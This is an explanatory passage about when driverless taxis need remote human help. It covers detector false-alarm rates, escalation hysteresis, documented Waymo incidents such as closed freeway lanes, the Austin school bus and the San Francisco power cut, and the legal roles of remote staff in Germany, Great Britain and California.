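In their own test, 85% of the alarms were right, because almost half of the clips showed a wrong action. On ordinary streets, fewer than one in a hundred of the same detector's alarms would be right. A published accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of difficult scenes in the test. The same caution applies to *nuReasoning*, in which experts agreed with about 82% of a model's "difficult" ratings. The clips came from logs that engineers had already filtered, and the figure doesn't count difficult clips that the model rated as easy.

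A detector can be useful even if only 9% of its calls are necessary. Under the decision rule, answering its calls is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 11.5 times as bad as a call. The obstacle is staffing. If 1,000 vehicles each meet a new scene every ten seconds, the detector makes about 3,900 calls an hour. At 90 seconds per call, that keeps 98 people busy, although 9 could handle the necessary calls.

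A second detector can filter the alarms. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, 90% of the remaining alarms are correct, and the number of misses rises from 5 to about 10. But independence is hard to achieve. Two models that use the same blurred image are likely to make the same mistake, so a LiDAR check and a vision-language model make a better pair than two vision-language models.

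### Moving back down

A signal that hovers around a threshold would make the level switch back and forth, like the network delay at the edge of an ODD. The remedy is again to use separate thresholds for moving up and down, which is called hysteresis. Suppose that every second a taxi estimates the probability that it will need help, and gets 4%, 6%, 4%, 6%, 3% and 1%. With a single threshold of 5%, it changes level four times. If it moves up above 5% and back down only below 2%, it changes twice.

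*LSRE* (2025) presents a method for detecting dangerous scenes in real time. In 30 minutes of normal driving in a simulator, filtering with hysteresis reduced false alarms from 8.29% of video frames to 0.98%. Those 30 minutes contained no dangerous events, so the result doesn't show how long the filter would delay a genuine alarm. It is safer to raise the level immediately and slow only its reduction.

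Returning slowly to a less cautious level also has drawbacks. Ma and colleagues' car releases a stop only after three clear observations in a row. In nine of its 13 failed runs, the car had largely or fully steered round the roadworks but did not get past them within 30 seconds, often because the software was still holding the stop. Pal instead holds each alert level for at least one second. In the dependability cage, only a person can restore full autonomous driving. This protects against a monitor that clears itself too early, but it keeps the person occupied after the van has passed the obstacle.

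### Urgency and type of help

How soon a vehicle needs help is separate from what kind of help it needs. FleetAgent outputs only how soon. The scale used by Ma and colleagues mixes the two, because its highest value is for a blocked lane, which requires a new manoeuvre but is not an immediate danger. A car waiting safely behind a closure would score 3 out of 3 on their scale and about 5 out of 10 on FleetAgent's.

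| | Needs a confirmation | Needs a path |
|---|---|---|
| Can wait | Taxi behind a parked lorry on a quiet street | Empty taxi at an unmapped car park |
| Cannot wait long | Taxi on a tram line, unsure whether the lane ahead is closed | Taxi at roadworks with an ambulance behind it |

No single score can both rank these four cases and show what each one needs. If high scores meant teleoperation and low scores meant supervision, a person would have to draw a path for the taxi on the tram line when a quick "yes" would be enough. Someone would also be asked to confirm a plan for the taxi at the car park, which doesn't have one.

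How a session begins doesn't show whether the vehicle needs remote assistance or remote driving. According to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, both can start at the vehicle's request or after the need comes to light in some other way. The software should therefore output both the scene's urgency, preferably as the time the vehicle can safely wait, and its level. Urgency determines the vehicle's place in the queue, and the level determines which person and tools it gets.

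## What goes wrong when a scene is put at the wrong level?

If software sets the level of a scene too low, the car drives into something it cannot handle. Setting the level too high makes the car wait for a person it does not need, and it may block the road while it waits. Even when the level is right, the car can make a mistake if the person gives it a wrong answer. Most of the well-documented cases involve Waymo, which has a large fleet and has to report its recalls to the US government. The public records seldom show what the software calculated, so the level each scene needed is partly inferred.

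### Cars that did not ask for help

Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past ramp closure signs into freeway roadworks once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo described these events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo said that in the May events the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, but it did not say how many cars each cause affected.

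Nothing in the filing suggests that any of these cars called for help before driving in. A car that does not recognise roadworks registers no uncertainty, and most triggers for requesting help miss this kind of confident mistake. A car that does recognise the cones could request help, but at 65 mph it covers about 145 metres in five seconds, so even a quick answer would probably come too late. The cars treated the scenes as autonomy scenes, but the right outcome for that software was "do not enter".

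A better label could have prevented the Phoenix events, because those closures were planned in advance. *When Stopping Fails* describes the Work Zone Data Exchange, a US Department of Transportation initiative that makes lane closures and detours available in machine-readable form. A fleet operator could use this data to mark a ramp as closed before any car gets there, but only where local authorities take part. For unannounced closures, the vehicle itself has to improve. If it recognises the cones in time, it can often stay in an open lane without help, which makes the scene an autonomy scene again.

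Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that recognises roadworks better and slows the car when it may be in them. Waymo also enabled remote staff to do more for a car that has already entered roadworks. Slowing down can change the scene's level because it gives a person time to help. In five seconds, a car covers 56 metres at 25 mph, compared with 145 metres at 65 mph.

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, although *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) dates the return of freeway rides to late July. On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from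 11 November. A department spokesperson called their freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets and filed another recall, which covers 4,488 cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. At the end of November the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo cannot yet reliably identify the few freeway scenes that are too hard for its cars, so "do not enter" covers all freeways, including many scenes the cars could handle.

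The car on Interstate 280 did not need a person either. The police were slowing the traffic, and the car only had to recognize this and stay behind them. Better software would have solved the problem. A faster operator would have made no difference unless the car had requested help.

In another case the software detected the danger but responded wrongly. On 20 April an unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The scene called for a stop, as did the flooded road in the earlier example. The software needed a stricter rule for what to do after detecting such water. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

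Another recall, concerning hand signals, followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions but something then temporarily hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. If so, the car had recognised the gesture but did not keep acting on it. *When Stopping Fails* cites a gesture-recognition system that was right almost 97% of the time under controlled conditions. That score measures whether software can read a signal, but a car must also keep following the signal when a lorry passes in front of the officer.

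### A wrong answer from a person

The best-documented wrong answer appears in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children on an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and an oncoming, unoccupied Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so.

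Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash. The board has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent gave that answer.

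The car treated this as a supervision scene, but the scene may have needed no person at all. The car had already stopped, and a school bus usually moves on within a minute or two, so software that could wait for the bus to leave would have kept the scene at the autonomy level. But Waymo's software did not always wait. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Asking a person was therefore a reasonable precaution.

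The agent's answer was wrong rather than late, so a faster operator would not have helped. The agent was in Michigan, so the delay from overseas centres that Senator Markey's office criticised was not a factor either. A better procedure might have helped. A wrong "no" may endanger a child, while a wrong "yes" only makes the car wait briefly, so Waymo could accept a "yes" from one agent but require two to agree on a "no".

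Suppose each agent wrongly answers "no" once in 200 such questions. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 40,000. But two agents who see the same image would not make fully independent mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. The car could also refuse to act on a "no" while its own software still gave a substantial probability that the stop arm was out.

### Too many requests at once

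On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases the car first sent a request for a person to confirm that it could go. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, "out of an abundance of caution".

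Some traffic lights failed at noon, but Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or almost two per car. Waymo notes that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

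Waymo's later changes imply that most of the dark junctions needed no human help, so the software had set their level too high. The unnecessary requests for help then delayed other cars in the queue.

Faster answers would have helped that evening, but as the staffing calculation showed, a fleet can hardly keep enough people on duty for such a surge. Changing the label is cheaper than adding staff. Waymo now marks areas without power, and it has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights so that it can react earlier. But the same label does not suit every dark junction. Police officers had to direct traffic at some of them, and a car may need a person to confirm an officer's signals even if it can handle a dark light without help.

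The jams also exposed a weakness in helping cars one at a time. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. An agent who answers requests in the order they arrive may release a car that has no room to move.

The queue does not explain every stop. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that firefighters reached the electrical substation behind the power cut at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before requests surged, and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move the car to make room for other crews.

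### Stops that did harm

The same power cut shows how a stationary car can harm people without hitting them. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 pm. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Elsewhere, a Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. A dispatcher who had called about this car was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the city first warned robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

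In both cases, people outside the car had to escalate. A car that has stopped without hitting anything may not detect that an ambulance needs the space, so it may never send a request for help. The hotline was therefore as important as the cars' own requests, but it also had a queue. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to it, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold.

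In these scenes, someone had to get the car out of the way. If the software could still drive, a remote agent could have set a path, so a faster response at the teleoperation level would have helped. If the car itself had failed, only someone physically there could have moved it. The city's records do not show which happened.

The two sides also count such events differently. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency staff had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four. The city estimates from Waymo's figures that up to 64 stops ended with someone retrieving the car, but Waymo says this number includes cars parked out of the way. Waymo apologised for the disruption at a later hearing and agreed with officials that companies rely too much on emergency staff to move disabled vehicles, according to a summary by San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA).

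*When Stopping Fails* collects 11 entries on similar problems, including one about a mass shooting in Austin in 2026 in which three people died and 14 needed hospital treatment. A driverless car stopped in the road near the scene and blocked an ambulance crew until emergency staff steered it away by hand. The car had treated stopping as the safe outcome, but it probably needed a path out of the way. A remote agent who joined quickly enough could have supplied one. A better vehicle would have recognised the ambulance and made room by itself.

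The levels in the next table are inferences from the short descriptions in the review.

| Case | What happened | Level the scene probably needed | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather in Austin | Several cars pulled over and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp | "Do not enter", before the storm arrived | An earlier label and a better choice of stopping place |
| North Beach, San Francisco, 2023 | About ten robotaxis stopped in narrow streets at the same time and could not move | None, if remote staff could not move them either | A vehicle that can still pull over after a failure |
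| Police stop in San Francisco, 2022 | A car without headlights stopped for police, moved forward when the officer walked away, then stopped again | Supervision, to confirm when the police had finished | A rule that the car stays put until a person releases it |

The review draws on news reports, public hearings and city documents, so it can show that stopping sometimes does harm but not how often. Some entries describe a single event, others describe a recurring problem, and one involves a delivery robot instead of a car. The researchers call the collection a small sample and note that no central system records such incidents. They also have no count of harmless stops, because nobody would report those to a newspaper. Calculating a rate of harm would require that count or the number of miles driven.

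### What has to happen after the stop

A vehicle in a minimal risk condition must eventually leave it. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examine this step for private cars and find little about it in regulations and standards. They list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, in three groups: failures during driving, such as a hardware fault or a lost connection; reaching the limits of the operational design domain (ODD); and situations the designers did not consider.

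The reason for the stop affects what the remote operator can do next. If a shower caused it and the rain has ended, the car may be able to rejoin traffic. If a sensor has failed, the operator has to decide whether the car should stay where it is or "limp" a short distance to a safer place. In either case, the operator first needs to understand the surroundings, the people on board and the state of the vehicle, often using data from the same sensors that may have caused the stop.

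Where the car stops matters as much as why. A car stopped in a motorway lane is in danger and should usually move to the hard shoulder, but Kröger and Brettin point out that moving it can make things worse. The connection may fail halfway, the fault may cause the car to swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers may not expect a stationary car to start moving. Once the car is on the hard shoulder, staying there may be safer than accelerating back into fast traffic, even if the fault has gone.

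A simple comparison captures this choice. If h is the expected harm for each minute that the car stands still, t is the number of minutes until a recovery crew arrives, and m is the expected harm from moving it now, the operator should move the car when

h × t > m

The table uses invented values and assumes that a crew needs 30 minutes.

| Where the car is standing | h, per minute | Harm from staying (h × t) | Harm from moving (m) | Better choice |
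|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | 0.5 | 15 | 2 | Move |
| Hard shoulder | 0.02 | 0.6 | 2 | Stay |
| Quiet city street | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Stay |
| The same street, with an ambulance behind the car | 2 | 60 | 0.5 | Move at once |

In the last two rows, the car and its fault are the same, but the arrival of the ambulance reverses the decision. Somebody therefore has to keep reassessing a stopped car while it is on the road, and h has to include harm to people outside the surrounding traffic, such as a patient waiting for the ambulance.

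Sometimes both choices carry too much risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a vehicle should not drive in areas where it could not stop at an acceptable risk, even if it can drive there well. Under the three-level scheme, a labeller would have to judge a stretch of road partly by its stopping places.

Restarting after a stop may also require a minimum level of human involvement. Kröger and Brettin read ISO 23793-1 as requiring human interaction before a vehicle resumes its trip from a minimal risk condition. A fleet that follows this rule cannot treat the restart as an autonomy scene, even if the software has cleared the fault itself. They read the European Union's regulation as less strict, because it accepts a self-check by the automated driving system, confirmation by an operator, or both.

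Two collisions show why the decision to move needs care. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane, and a remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. *When Stopping Fails* describes an earlier case in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and a driverless car then dragged the person along. The greater danger in that case was that the car moved before anyone had established where the pedestrian was, although the review discusses it as a harmful stop.

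Kröger and Brettin worked through five of their reasons in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, so their paper describes the decisions operators make but doesn't measure how well they make them. In most of the cases they examined, the vehicle could stop safely. In some, it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or operating outside its design conditions, so they ask whether such vehicles need continuous monitoring from outside. They also note that a hard shoulder with room for one car may not have room for several cars from a fleet.

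### The errors in proportion

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rivers cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

Most of the incidents in this section do not affect these figures. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the 11 closed-lane events in October and November, nobody hit the school bus, and a delayed ambulance does not count as a crash. The crash record is good evidence that the cars rarely hurt people by colliding with them, but it does not show how often they block a street or enter a closed one.

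The closed-lane events were also rare. They happened over 40 days, and Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so there was roughly one event for every 260,000 trips. But only freeway trips could have led to one. If one trip in ten used a freeway, the rate would be one in 26,000 freeway trips. Waymo's published figures do not show the real share of trips that use freeways.

Seeing no collisions in 11 events is only weak evidence of safety. Even if each event independently had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. The people at risk would be road workers on foot next to fast-moving cars.

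A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still exceed the risk limit in one kind of scene. California's regulator acted on that distinction when it closed the freeways to Waymo's cars but let them continue on city streets. A scene-based scheme makes the same distinction on a smaller scale by applying the limit to each scene instead of to the fleet's average.

Human drivers make some of the same mistakes. In Austin, five other vehicles passed the school bus illegally, at least four of them before the Waymo car moved. Those drivers each made their own decision, but thousands of Waymo cars run the same software, which is how seven of them could enter closed lanes on one day. Shared software should also make errors easier to correct, since one update reaches every car, but the updates have not always worked. Cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the June update,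 and according to Claims Journal, most of the school-bus violations NHTSA is investigating happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

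## Who is legally responsible at each level?

Traffic law traditionally gives most duties to the driver, including obeying the rules of the road and answering for mistakes. A driverless taxi has nobody in that role, so lawmakers have created new ones, such as Germany's "technical supervision", Britain's licensed operator and California's remote assistant. These roles depend on a person's job and tools and usually last for a whole shift or trip, whereas a scene's level can change within seconds. Someone must also be legally responsible for scenes at the autonomy level, because a car that needs no human help can still hit somebody.

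### Germany: technical supervision

Germany regulates self-driving and remotely driven vehicles separately. An act on autonomous driving, in force since 28 July 2021, added rules for driverless vehicles to the Road Traffic Act. An ordinance, the AFGBV, completed these rules on 1 July 2022, according to the transport ministry's draft of the later rules on remote driving, *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2024). The AFGBV covers operating permits, the approval of defined operating areas, registration and market surveillance (text reproduced by Verkehrslexikon).

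Under the Road Traffic Act, a driverless vehicle needs a "technical supervision", a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres from a distance. This person does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal risk condition, propose a way forward and send the data the person needs to assess the proposal. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the person gives it and refuse one that would endanger somebody.

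The scene with the horse fits this procedure almost exactly, because the taxi needs only a person's approval to cross the continuous line.

The person performing the technical supervision must also switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, respond to reports about the state of its systems, and contact the passengers after a stop. This person is not legally the driver. Most of the remaining duties fall on the manufacturer and on the keeper, the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense. The keeper must maintain the vehicle and make sure that somebody performs the technical supervision. The vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition when it meets the limits of its system or loses its radio link.

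### Germany: remote driving

Bundesgesetzblatt's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025), or StVFernLV, sets the rules for remotely driven vehicles. *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*, a note by the law firm CMS, describes it as a five-year trial framework, in effect from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030. Older individual exemptions remain possible until the end of 2026, after which the ordinance takes precedence.

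Under the ordinance, the remote person is legally the driver while they control the vehicle or are required to. A remote driver who looks away from the screen therefore remains responsible. The driver may drive only one vehicle at a time, and both the driver and the control station must be in Germany. Before each shift, the driver must take a breath test to show they have not been drinking, and the station must continuously check that the driver is present and attentive.

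The keeper needs the Federal Motor Transport Authority to approve the vehicle together with its remote-driving equipment, and a state authority to approve the operating area. To get the area approved, the keeper submits a map with details such as speed limits, level crossings, schools, danger spots and mobile network coverage. The state authority compares what the equipment can do with what the area requires. It has to consider fog and snowdrifts, examine places with poor reception, such as tunnels, and check under real conditions that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition there.

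This approval resembles the teleoperation operational design domain (ODD) that Brettin and colleagues propose, because it depends partly on whether the vehicle can stop safely. But an approved area is a list of roads, and it does not determine the level of any scene on them, since a remotely driven car needs someone to steer it even on an empty street.

The ordinance also limits delay. The time from camera to screen plus the time from the driver's controls to the vehicle's actuators may not exceed 0.2 seconds unless the keeper takes extra measures. Above that limit, the system has to calculate a lower speed and show it to the driver:

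adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay

The car then travels no further during the longer delay than it previously did in 0.2 seconds. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds must slow to 40 km/h. If the delay persists, the system repeats the calculation from the new speed, which gives 32 km/h and then 25.6 km/h. Read literally, the rule keeps slowing the car step by step until the connection recovers. The speed may never exceed 80 km/h.

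If the connection breaks or an important system fails, the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering other road users. The ordinance defines this as a standstill in as safe a place as possible, with the hazard lights on. At the edge of the approved area, either the vehicle or the driver may make the stop. Remote driving can resume only after someone has identified and removed the cause.

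The ordinance allows the stopping function to use less automation than the Road Traffic Act requires for highly automated driving. This is hard to reconcile with Brettin and colleagues' view that a system able to stop safely without a driver is SAE Level 4. The ordinance requires a demanding result but sets a low technical minimum, so much depends on how strictly the authorities test the stopping function.

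### Great Britain: the user-in-charge and the licensed operator

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility differently. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A person in the vehicle who is in a position to take control but is not driving is the "user-in-charge". The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself, but must take over after a proper request and remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

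A journey without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, which has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This duty belongs to a company rather than to the employee who answers a call, so it covers the whole trip, even when scenes along the way need different levels of human involvement.

The Act treats a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. Some vehicles at the supervision level therefore meet this definition and others do not. A taxi probably meets it when a person answers a query from the taxi about a parked lorry, but probably not when someone watches every second with a finger on a stop button.

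California makes a similar distinction, but it requires only that an autonomous vehicle be capable of operating within its ODD without "active physical control or monitoring by a natural person". A capable car therefore keeps its status in California when its fleet monitors it as a precaution, although under the British wording that monitoring may affect its status. The working definition of the scene levels is closer to California's, since an empty street stays at the autonomy level even when somebody is watching.

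The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on later regulations. The government plans to have the full system of authorisation and operator licensing in place in the second half of 2027, with pilots of passenger services under separate permits from spring 2026. On that timetable, the roles of user-in-charge and licensed operator still exist mainly in legislation in late 2026.

The law on remote driving is less settled. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, recommended that driving a vehicle remotely from beyond line of sight should require official permission. It also proposed that remote drivers should not face prosecution for faults outside their control, such as a failed connection. The 2024 Act did not create a full licensing system for remote driving.

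### California: remote assistants and remote drivers

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the requirements for remote staff, and its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies them to commercial fleets. The definitions of remote assistance and remote driving largely follow SAE International's. The rules also settle a disputed point by treating a person who alerts the automated driving system to the need for a minimal risk condition as a remote assistant.

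The table compares California's two roles with the German remote driver.

| Requirement | Remote assistant, California | Remote driver, California | Remote driver, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid | Valid, held for three years | European, held for three years |
| Driving record | No specific rule | At most one point; no at-fault injury crash in the last three years | At most three points |
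| Official approval | No individual permit | Individual permit | Keeper names the person when applying for the operating area |
| Training | Certification for each type of request | Certification for each remote-driving task | Eleven prescribed subjects |
| Employment | Employee, contractor or designee | Employee, contractor or designee | Employee of the keeper |
| Place of work | No rule that it must be in the US | No rule that it must be in the US | Germany |

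The difference between California's two roles matters most for scenes at the teleoperation level. Staff who drive the car with a joystick must hold a permit and have a good driving record, while staff who suggest paths may need only a valid licence and the company's own training. The lighter requirements make sense if the car reliably checks the suggested path, but if it doesn't, a badly drawn path can also injure someone.

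The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, states that foreign licences count as valid, which allows staff to work from abroad. Waymo's use of agents with Philippine licences, which Senator Markey's office criticised, is therefore compatible with the licence requirement. The paper adds that remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, while those of lighter vehicles have no such limit.

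Both assistants and remote drivers must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, and they must follow instructions from emergency services. During a police stop, they may not move the vehicle unless an officer directs them to. The San Francisco car that moved forward when an officer walked away shows why the police-stop rule is useful, but the rule binds only the remote person and doesn't prevent the software from moving the car by itself.

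The rules set no ratio of staff to vehicles. A company has to describe how it assigns requests and how it decides the number of assistants it needs. Its safety case must also describe response times and state the average and maximum delay between vehicle and assistant. Unlike Germany's ordinance, the staff rules set no numerical limit on delay, so the DMV has to judge whether a company's figures are good enough.

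From 1 July 2026, companies with lighter driverless vehicles must certify that remote staff who know the vehicle's situation answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The companies must also direct their fleets to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message. During the San Francisco power cut, one call to Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the Assembly's paper.

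A company still has duties at the autonomy level. It needs a system and process for continuously monitoring each driverless vehicle's status and connection, including a redundant communications network. Software can do this monitoring without anyone following each vehicle's driving, so the requirement does not make every street a supervision scene.

### What California counts as a failure

The choice between assistance and remote driving also affects official statistics. California requires companies to report a "vehicle immobilization" when a driverless vehicle stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. The stop counts if a remote driver steers the vehicle around an obstacle, but apparently not if an assistant draws a path that the vehicle follows by itself, even if it blocked the road for just as long.

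San Francisco estimates that at most 64 of Waymo's 1,593 long stops during the power cut required someone to retrieve the car, so no more than about 4% would meet this part of the definition. The reports will show how often cars could not recover with assistance alone, but they will omit most of the waiting that assistance causes. To measure blocked roads, a regulator would need to count long stops by duration, regardless of how they ended.

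Police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for an alleged traffic violation since 1 July 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notice goes to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer reports a clear danger of injury.

The notice has no fixed penalty, and officers do not have to send the DMV a copy. According to the Assembly's paper, it is also unclear how the police could contact the department to check that a company had forwarded a notice properly. The notice applies only when the automated driving system was driving. If a person was steering remotely, an officer first has to find out who that was.

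California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists restrictions the department can impose on fleet size, location, speed and weather. Previously, its only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit. It can now exclude one kind of road, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways, without stopping the rest of the service.

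### United Nations rules

WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, works on the regulation for automated driving systems. The regulation sets conditions for approving a system but leaves compensation claims and most criminal law to individual countries. The keeper, operator or manufacturer of an approved system can therefore still be liable after a crash.

WP.1, the forum for road safety, oversees the international conventions on road traffic. The 1968 Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, an amendment has treated this requirement as met when a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical and traffic law. The amendment removes an obstacle to driverless vehicles but does not specify who is responsible in the driver's place when something goes wrong.

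WP.1 also discusses "remote management", which a 2024 informal document uses to cover remote driving, monitoring and assistance, according to Shi and colleagues. Bogdoll and colleagues had earlier used the term for tasks other than driving, such as dispatching vehicles and talking to passengers. Because these meanings differ and the informal document does not bind any country, a national permit for "remote management" would need to define whether it allows a person to steer.

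### Where the legal lines fall

The table sets the legal roles against the scene levels. "Probably" marks cases that the legal wording does not clearly settle.

| Human involvement | Germany | Great Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | Keeper and manufacturer, with technical supervision available | Authorised self-driving entity and licensed operator | Manufacturer |
| Supervision, on request | Technical supervision | Licensed operator, through its staff | Remote assistant |
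| Supervision, continuous and necessary | Does not meet the conditions for an autonomous vehicle | Does not count as travelling autonomously | Does not meet the definition of an autonomous vehicle |
| Teleoperation, with a human-made path | Technical supervision, probably | Licensed operator, probably | Remote assistant, probably |
| Teleoperation, with human steering | Remote driver | Driver under ordinary traffic law, probably | Remote driver |

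Most of the legal distinctions fall within the supervision and teleoperation levels. Drawing a path is teleoperation, but a person who does it probably has the same legal role as one who only gives a confirmation, which is supervision. Using a steering wheel is also teleoperation, but it changes the person's legal role. A fleet that records only "teleoperation" therefore cannot tell from its labels which law applied.

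Scenes that need continuous supervision are the most awkward case. If a car can pass a junction safely only while somebody watches, it isn't clearly autonomous at that moment under any of the three systems. A company may have to put a person in the car, use an approved form of remote driving or avoid the junction.

### One collision under three laws

An SAE Level 4 taxi stops behind a van that blocks its lane. A person in the operations centre draws a path around the van, partly along a cycle lane. The taxi checks the path, chooses its own speed and sets off. It then hits a cyclist whom neither the person nor the software noticed in time. The scene belongs to the teleoperation level because a person supplied the path.

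In Germany, the taxi's keeper is strictly liable, so the injured cyclist can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The keeper's compulsory insurance normally pays. If an autonomous driving function caused the crash, the Road Traffic Act limits this strict liability to 10 million euros for deaths and injuries. The compensation may be lower if the cyclist was partly at fault.

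The person who drew the path would be liable only if the cyclist could prove carelessness. The keeper's insurance has to cover the technical supervision too. The manufacturer might also have to pay, because German law requires the taxi to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre, and its failure to do so could be evidence of a defect.

If the person had steered the taxi with a wheel and pedals, the keeper would still be strictly liable, but they would be the driver. German law presumes that a driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. The insurance for a remotely driven vehicle must also cover the driver's liability. The remote driver could also face penalties under ordinary traffic law.

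Neither German regime clearly covers a path drawn with a mouse. The Road Traffic Act's rules on technical supervision mainly describe a person who approves manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, though they also mention manoeuvres given by the person. The StVFernLV requires a control station with hand and foot controls, which drawing a path does not use. Technical supervision is therefore the better fit, but a court could still have to decide whether a person who invents a detailed path has gone beyond it.

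In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. A cyclist hit by the vehicle would not have to prove whether the software or a person working remotely made the mistake. The insurer could try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the regulator could take action against the self-driving entity for unsafe driving or against the operator for poor oversight.

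The difficult question is whether the taxi was driving itself. If the person drew the path and disconnected, there is a fairly strong case that it was. If the person stayed connected to stop the taxi in an emergency, a lawyer could argue that somebody was monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention, so it was not driving itself. Staying connected may be safer for the cyclist, so it would be odd if it also made compensation harder to get. Courts have not yet had to decide this under the new system.

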